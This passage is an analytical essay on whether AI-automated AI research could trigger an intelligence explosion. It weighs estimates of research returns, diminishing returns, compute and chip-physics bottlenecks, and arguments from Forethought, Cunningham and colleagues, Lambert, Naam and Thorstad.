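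This jump is separate from the feedback loop. It happens once, when machines replace or vastly outnumber human researchers, and it would happen even if r were well below 1. How much it speeds up progress depends on λ. Cutting the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one month would require six times as much research labour if λ were 1, and about 20 times as much if λ were 0.6. Eth and Davidson use six months as a rough figure for the recent doubling time and guess that full automation might reduce it to a month or two.

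The jump could also be much smaller than the number of copies suggests. Early systems might match human experts only by thinking for a very long time. If they needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. AI also takes over research one task at a time, and it already does some of the work, so part of the speed-up would arrive before full automation. As long as people had to do even a tenth of the work at the old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. But that tenth would then take up nearly all the time, so automating it could cause a sudden acceleration.

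Even a loop that slows down over time might therefore begin with a burst of rapid progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total gain of about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If we continue their series, efficiency rises 64-fold in 14 months, compared with about fivefold at the pace assumed before automation. The next doubling, the seventh, takes about six months, which matches that earlier pace. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes one month, the second takes 19 days, the third takes 12, and the formula reaches infinity in less than three months.

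### Software, chip design and chip production

So far, the stock of chips has been treated as fixed. In practice, AI could also enlarge it through the other two loops described in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

In the software loop, a company can put a better prompt or a new tool into use within hours, but training a leading model from scratch may take several months. In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more calculation per chip or per dollar, and the new chips run more AI researchers. The designs must still be tested, manufactured and installed, so the cycle typically takes a few years. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips, along with the factories, machines and power supplies this requires. A leading chip factory takes roughly two to four years to build and equip, not counting the time its suppliers need to expand.

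The production loop is unusual because it could work without new ideas. If automated factories made everything needed to build more automated factories, their number would grow exponentially, at a rate set by how long a factory takes to build another. If technology also improved, the growth would be hyperbolic, as in Roodman's example of an economy that reinvests in both equipment and knowledge.

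Loops can also reach the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose doubling research effort yields 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance per dollar. If the company spends the same amount of money on replacement chips, it can run 2^1.3, or about 2.5, times as many AI researchers. The combined return is 1.3, so the process accelerates.

Past returns to chip research look high enough to make AI's contribution to it important. In earlier work cited by Forethought, Davidson estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending over the long run, and about five times for AI chips from 2006 to 2022. He may have overestimated both. The spending also paid for laboratories, equipment and physical tests, so we shouldn't expect the same return from extra AI thinking alone.

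The delays matter because the equation assumes that every improvement immediately produces more research. A fixed delay stops the formula from reaching infinity on any particular date, even when r is above 1. If every generation takes at least two years to reach the researchers, a hundred generations take at least 200 years. Growth can still be faster than exponential, since each generation may improve on the last by a larger factor.

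Training time could slow the software loop in the same way. Forethought suggests developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, because their lengths add up to less than ten times the first. If each run takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months.

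Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to improve the model. An explosion without a fixed minimum delay therefore requires r to stay above 1 while training runs keep getting shorter, and developers might not manage both. Using a separate, simple model, Davidson estimated that the need to retrain would make the transition from full automation to superhuman AI take about one to three times as long. That would delay an explosion without preventing it, though the estimate assumes that retraining can build on earlier training.

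### Forethought's probabilities and ceilings

Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, that hardware stays constant from then on, and that people don't step in to slow things down. They hesitate to give a number because they fear readers will put too much weight on it.

The range comes from their uncertainty about r. Based on past software progress, they would guess that r is between 1 and 4, but past researchers had ever more chips for their experiments. With the chips held fixed, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that allows for either a fizzle or an explosion. They think the probability of some kind of intelligence explosion is higher than their software-only figure, because companies would probably keep adding chips.

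Growth might also stay close to exponential if people obstructed AI research whenever progress seemed frightening and encouraged it whenever progress seemed slow. Forethought compares this to the covid pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell. Without such reactions, near-exponential growth would require r to be almost exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

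No explosion of this kind could go on forever, because there is a limit to what better software can get out of a fixed set of chips. As software approached that limit, r would fall towards zero, and progress would begin to slow once r dropped below 1. Eth and Davidson see little reason to think that the limit lies just above human ability. Humans were merely the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. AI developers also use far more computation to train a system than a human brain performs while growing up, so there should be room for more efficient learning. Eth and Davidson also point out that if AI takes over research early, more improvements will remain to be found and r is more likely to be above 1. These are good reasons to doubt that the limit is very low, but they don't show how high it is.

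Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, assume that after AI takes over the research, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient (6 to 16 factors of ten) before reaching its limits. They run their model many times with different combinations of this limit, an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, and values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, which include the contribution from growing compute, though in the model all the progress comes from software.

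That 60% is better read as a forecast of unusually fast progress than as the probability of a self-sustaining explosion, because a large initial jump can compress three years into one even if r is below 1 and the doublings then get longer. It is therefore not directly comparable with Eth and Davidson's range of 30% to 60%. Both forecasts depend heavily on the input ranges their authors chose. Running the model thousands of times shows what those choices imply but adds no evidence about the true value of r.

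## Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Diminishing returns are the main theoretical objection to an intelligence explosion. Few people dispute that AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easier improvements, but they disagree about whether better AI adds research capacity faster than the difficulty grows, which happens if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Sceptics usually start from studies of how quickly research gets harder in other industries, which economists carried out before AI could do any of that research.

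### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

An Asterisk magazine essay disputing their conclusion traces this equation to the economist Paul Romer's model of growth. The equation allows a simple test. If an industry keeps growing at the same rate while employing more and more researchers, each researcher must be contributing less growth than before.

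Bloom and colleagues' standard example is chip density. It kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but by the time of their study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in chip research productivity at about 6.8% a year. Everywhere they looked, including crop yields and medicine, Bloom and colleagues found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply. The blog Nintil notes a follow-up that applied the method outside the United States.

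Whether ideas count as getting harder to find depends on the baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that exponential growth is an odd thing to treat as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first did. Needing eighteen times as many people to achieve that seems modest. For AI that improves AI, though, percentage growth is the right measure, because each doubling of software efficiency doubles research labour, however efficient the software already is.

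Falling research productivity is weaker evidence about r than it seems. In the equation for the loop, productivity falls if improvements get even slightly harder to find, which is the case whenever β is above zero. The loop can still accelerate as long as λ, the benefit of extra research effort, is larger than β.

The chip figures illustrate this. At 6.8% a year, an 18-fold decline takes about 42 years, enough for 21 doublings of density. The number of researchers doubled just over four times over that period, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density, which puts r near 5. This estimate credits the researchers with all of the progress, although better equipment and larger factories also contributed. The favourite example of ideas getting harder to find therefore comes from an industry with returns far above the threshold. Chip companies had to keep hiring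 researchers because denser chips couldn't do the research. If they could have, and if doubling the density had doubled the research, chip progress would have sped up dramatically.

Chips are a favourable case. If a field's output grows 2% a year while its research effort grows 4%, its r is only 0.5, and automating its research would produce a burst of progress that fades.

Bloom and colleagues attribute exponential growth to large increases in research effort, which offset the fall in productivity. The usual reply to the objection is therefore that AI could increase research effort with every improvement in software, whereas human effort grows slowly. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and spared them from repeating one another's work, so progress could speed up even when each improvement took more effort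 than the last. The reply works only if AI adds effort fast enough, which depends on the value of r for AI software.

### Why r for AI software is so uncertain

Researchers usually estimate r from two growth rates. While software efficiency S grows at a steady rate, extra research effort L is just offsetting the extra difficulty, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of S)/(growth rate of L).

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys this method and others. In most studies the input is research spending or the number of full-time researchers, and the output is usually patents or total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Neither output is a clean measure of ideas. The survey also cites two pooled analyses of earlier work. One found a small β, meaning that research gets only slightly harder as the stock of ideas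 grows. The other found a λ well below 1, meaning that adding researchers brings fairly steep diminishing returns. When both numbers are small, modest errors in either can move r across the threshold. If λ is 0.4, for example, r is 2 when β is 0.2 and 0.8 when β is 0.5.

The older estimates are even further apart. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of the exponent on existing ideas (1 − β) that range from 0.02 to 1.44. At the bottom of that range, research gets harder almost as fast as it advances, and at the top, each discovery makes the next one easier. Porter and Stern got values from 0.02 to 1.19 in a single paper, depending on how they set up the model. These studies used data on patents and national economies, so we can learn little about AI from them, but they show how much an answer can depend on the choice of model.

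A more basic problem for AI is that nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers measure how much AI models have improved, subtract the part that extra computing power explains, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published results. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate threefold growth a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. For the whole process of building a model, Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold growth a year and Anson Ho (2026) estimates tenfold.

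To calculate r from these rates, we also need the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of staff growth at leading AI companies are around two- to threefold a year. The table shows what r would be if total research effort doubled or tripled each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
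| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The same few years of history therefore support anything from a quick slowdown to a very rapid acceleration. The rows don't all measure the same thing, so averaging them wouldn't help.

Research effort may be as hard to measure as efficiency. A company's headcount includes people who do no research. Computing power is also part of the effort, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. No company publishes how much it spends on running AI systems to do research, which is now the figure that matters most. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six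 months. As that share becomes significant, research effort grows much faster than headcount, and r would be lower unless software progress sped up to match.

Past values may also be too high if the stock of chips stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones, so some apparent software progress depended on having more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves capability at 100, but if compute also grows tenfold, capability rises to 10,000. Similarly, Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress really comes from better data, and some of those improvements, such as filtering poor text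 out of the training set, can probably be made only once.

Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 for r with fixed chips is thus a judgement about how far to lower an already very uncertain figure.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, progress in software efficiency speeds up even when the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay the same.

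Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In Epoch's data, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a score about 15 points higher, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

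With r at 1, progress sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort. Each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. For progress to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

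To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, and nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, staff would have had to report a gain of around tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be getting stronger.

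The 9% is probably too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and research also depends on computing power for experiments, so making people faster raises total research effort by a smaller factor. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point. The loop would then have about a fifth of the strength it needs.

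The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. If software efficiency really grows tenfold a year, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to around 7%. The 9% figure would then be above the threshold, which would imply that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun, while the 3% figure would still be below it. I would not put much weight on a result that changes with one disputed input. Two of the co-authors call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

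The trend matters more than the current value. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point of capability than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each further point lets AI take over a larger part of the job, the loop could pass the threshold even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate.

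It could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose that building a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to almost nothing, total efficiency no more than doubles. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. If the basic programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. An acceleration over a few months would therefore be weak evidence that an explosion had started.

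### Rising costs

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that the best current data imply the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He bases his chart of the loop's strength on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which gives a shortfall near the bottom of that range if labour counts as a third of research effort. Naam argues that progress gets harder at every step and takes exponentially more resources to continue at the same pace, so AI companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

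Naam's estimate is reasonable for the present but hard to extend to a future in which AI does all the research. The loop is weak now partly because people and their experiments still make up most of the effort, so a better model adds only a little to the total. Once AI supplies all the labour, the outcome depends on whether r is above 1. Naam replies, correctly, that full automation does not eliminate diminishing returns, but progress can accelerate despite them.

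The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from data on spending. According to the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

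Their results are evidence for a β above zero, and a larger β does lower r. But on almost any view, we should expect the price per unit of progress to rise. On a scale like the ECI, each additional point takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before, even when progress is steady. It would be strong evidence against an explosion if each doubling of software efficiency took more than twice as much research effort as the one before. Higher costs per point don't establish that, especially when some of the money pays for the chips that train and run the models.

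### Why more agents may not mean much more research

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI now improves AI, but argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that too much is lost in the process for a fast take-off. In his view, recursive self-improvement requires a loop that runs without people, produces a larger gain each time, and never loses efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three, and thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

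Lambert's main reason is that AI can so far automate only narrow parts of the research. AI agents are good at lowering a model's test loss, its error when predicting text it hasn't seen, but a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more useful. In the later stages of training, Lambert says, more than 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that automatically searches for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

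Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when making a model cheaper to run, and less where it takes many, as when designing a new architecture. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Noahpinion quotes, thinks most AI research belongs in the first group. Mathematics also has checkable answers, and within a few years AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving problems that human mathematicians had been unable to solve. Patel may be right about much of the day-to-day work, but he does not answer Lambert's worry about combining many improvements in one model, where the final test is a long and costly training run.

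Lambert also doubts that thousands of AI agents can work usefully on one problem. Copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas, and someone has to give them tasks. A researcher can manage three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If that part is 5% of the work, 100 workers can finish the job about 17 times as fast as one worker, but 10,000 workers can finish it only about 20 times as fast.

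Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* supports this with experiments on groups of AI agents. Extra agents solved many separate problems faster but helped much less with harder problems, and the gains soon shrank. Naam concludes that models which predict an intelligence explosion greatly overstate what extra copies can do. His evidence is more convincing for small groups than for large ones, because one of his charts covers 100 agents and the next extends the curve to a billion.

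If Lambert and Naam are right, λ is low for extra copies, and r is lower than many models assume. But developers can also use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model and run fewer copies of it, so the returns to better software don't come only from running more copies. Patel emphasises speed instead. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night, about ten times as fast as a person, would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. Using one very fast researcher avoids having to coordinate 50 slower ones, although it would still have to wait for experiments. But the gain in speed happens only once, so it would start a burst of progress without ensuring that it continued.

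Lambert's conditions are also stricter than they need to be. A loop can lose efficiency at every step and still accelerate if it gains more than it loses. His essay gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't measure them. He also quotes a passage about Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that growing complexity slows science. The passage supports Allen with a separate study, which found that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That peak came before aeroplanes, antibiotics and electronic computers, so a falling patent rate is weak evidence that technology has stalled.

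### Who has to prove what

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This requires very fast growth to continue through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad considers that an extraordinary claim, which needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he argues that what we know about research is evidence against it. Good ideas become harder to find, and a process that depends on many inputs can stall when any one of them runs short.

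Thorstad is right that showing how a loop could accelerate doesn't show that it will, and uncertainty about r is no argument for an explosion. His case is strongest against a long explosion that ends in minds vastly beyond ours. It is weaker against a shorter one, because a thousandfold gain in software efficiency is only ten doublings. Research has also had high returns before, as it did with chip density. The burden of proof also applies to anyone who claims that r for AI must be below 1, since the published rates of progress are consistent with values above and below 1.

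AI may also be able to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas in more than one way. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds diminishing returns into an economic model with two kinds of feedback. Advances in one area of research make other areas more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

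This is compatible with the finding that today's loop is too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback while people still do much of the research, whereas the simulation starts with software research fully automated. The economist Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure therefore depends on an assumption Lambert doubts, that AI can take over the difficult and poorly defined parts of research as well as the easy ones.

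## Could chips, electricity or money stop the loop?

An AI that does research needs chips to run on, more chips to test its ideas, electricity, and a company willing to pay for it all. Some of the resulting limits are physical, and money cannot remove them. Others are limits of supply, which the world could ease by building more chip factories and power stations, though that takes time. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite the two kinds together, although supply would run short decades before most of the physical limits mattered.

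### How close are chips to the limits of physics?

For about thirty years, chips got much faster without getting much hotter for their size. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained how this could work. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

power = C·V²·f,

where C is its capacitance (which sets how much charge a switch takes), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by 1.4, V² halves, and the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so it uses half the power. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, and the chip gives off no more heat than before.

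This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor at low voltage doesn't switch off completely, and lowering its switching threshold by less than a tenth of a volt lets about ten times as much current leak through. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks and speeds up, heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. Designers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and the fastest desktop chips today reach about 6. Transistors kept shrinking, and companies used the extra ones to do more calculations in parallel. That suits AI, since a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that chips can do this way.

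Heat is still the physical limit chip designers struggle with most. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and has a processor of about eight square centimetres. That is around 85 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. Cooling can handle more than that. In 1981, two Stanford engineers removed about 790 watts per square centimetre by pumping water through channels cut into the silicon. But better cooling costs money, takes up space and doesn't reduce the electricity the chip uses.

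Thermodynamics sets a much more distant limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, also at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each, or about 250 million times the minimum for one bit. But an operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum, and efficiency could double every two years for 36 years before reaching the limit.

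Ordinary chips will probably stop improving well before then, because they use most of their energy to move data. Charging one millimetre of wire on a chip takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 30 million times Landauer's minimum, so moving a number a few millimetres can take more energy than multiplying it.

Signals also take time to travel. In one tick of a three-gigahertz clock, light covers ten centimetres, and signals in a chip's wires are much slower. This matters most for how fast a single AI can think, because a language model has to pass each word through its layers in order. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and its chips exchange results twice per layer, taking a microsecond each time. The exchanges alone would limit it to 5,000 words a second, which is 500 times the speed Forethought assumed for its automated researchers. Most of each microsecond comes from equipment that engineers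 can improve, since light crosses a two-metre rack of chips in less than a hundredth of a microsecond.

Landauer's limit and the speed of light are unlikely to stop AI progress within a decade, but the end of Dennard scaling already affects it. Under Dennard's rules, the energy per switch fell by almost two-thirds with each new generation of chips, but with the voltage fixed it falls by less than a third. AI companies that want much more computing power therefore have to buy more chips and more electricity.

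### Research that waits for experiments

Even a fixed stock of chips could run a great many AI researchers. But they would have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method works, and those experiments would need the same chips. If a laboratory had a million brilliant AI researchers and no more chips than before, they might wait a long time to test their ideas.

Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to groups of AI agents, also applies to this queue. If waiting for experiments takes up 10% of a research project's time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times as fast.

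That calculation assumes that the project always needs the same experiments. But researchers with plenty of time to think can design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which companies raise compute per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. When σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute. Between zero and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a ceiling. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

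Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that ceiling from a standard formula:

speed of progress = [½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If K stays at 1, the speed cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ).

| Elasticity σ | Fastest possible progress with today's chips |
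|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the present speed |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI used an estimated elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software-only explosion would soon stall. Forethought gives economic estimates that correspond to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87. The ceilings also leave out diminishing returns, which would slow progress again once research ran as fast as the chips allowed.

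Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the price of compute with each company's wages and looked at how much compute the company used per employee. Two versions of this analysis gave opposite answers.

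In one version, the input is raw compute. Its price fell steeply compared with wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that it took a growing share of their spending. Companies do this when they can easily substitute one input for the other, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. In the other version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies paid anyway, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

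Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. It then depends on the usual condition that r, the returns to research, exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require improvements to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle which version is right. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include people who do no research. They also assume, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company always uses a third as much compute for research as for training. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, even though the second version is supposed to measure its effect. The estimate of 2.58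 also depends on how they calculate the price of compute. When they used a different method, it dropped to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

An elasticity of exactly 1 removes the ceiling but still makes an explosion harder. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, doubling the labour raises the total by only about 26%, and r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that this cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams to see how much their progress depends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

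### Gains that appear only at large scale

Chips may also limit what the experiments can discover. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). In these models, all the changes together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. The individual savings also overlapped, so inventions whose separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7 gave a factor of only 7.9 when combined.

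Most of the missing gain seems to depend on size. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both, a modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. They extended this trend to the largest models of 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,400, which is short of 22,000.

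If this is right, part of past software progress came from companies building larger models, in which an old invention gave a larger efficiency gain each year. As the best models got bigger, their efficiency would seem to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. With a fixed supply of chips, automated researchers would need new inventions to keep progress going, and Gundlach and colleagues found that inventions that bring large gains are rare.

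The factor of 352 is an extrapolation, though. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), thousands of times fewer than leading models have. The experiments also left out the methods companies now use after the main stage of training, including those that teach models to reason. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the gains depended on scale, but suggest this is because companies that expect to have more chips look for methods that will work well with more chips. If the supply stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of the chips they have, as university laboratories already do.

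### Can researchers manage with smaller experiments?

Many important inventions took very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and calculated what the original experiments required. About half needed no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed hardware but hardly any calculation, because they were faster ways of getting the same mathematical result. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat in just over a day.

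These figures count only published successes, not the failed attempts or the later work that showed an idea still worked in a large model. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount also rose about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, although that is only a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used to train leading models in 2025.

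Small experiments help only if researchers can use them to identify the methods that will work at full size. Gundlach and colleagues worry that some improvements look unimpressive, or even harmful, until somebody tries them in a large model. The transformer is a reassuring case because its advantage was already about eightfold in small models, so a small test would have revealed its value, though understated it.

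Forethought also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Automated researchers could also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Better software doesn't allow more experiments close to the size of the largest models, and a sceptic might argue that only those count. But Forethought points out that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest models grew faster than the world's supply of chips, and algorithms kept improving anyway. This is good evidence that a shortage of large experiments doesn't stop progress. The shortage could still slow it, because the number of researchers grew fast over the same period and may have compensated.

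Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so that limited compute would hardly slow an explosion early on but might well stop it later. The early effect is larger than this suggests, because by the formula above, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 32 times if ρ is 0 but only about 10 times if it is −0.2. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, a much larger rise than most definitions of an intelligence explosion require.

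Better software also lets each AI researcher run on fewer chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a laboratory with a fixed number of people and chips and finds that an explosion requires this gain in efficiency as well as more capable AI. More capable AI can take over more tasks, but the same chips then have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Capability and efficiency must each improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07, where 1 is the threshold, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The returns on capability are higher, at 3.45, but just as uncertain. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and including them could only lower that figure.

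Making AI cheaper to run doesn't help much if the extra thinking achieves little. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept making progress at around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The test covered one task and one run, so it is better evidence about present agents than about automated research in general.

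### How fast can supply grow?

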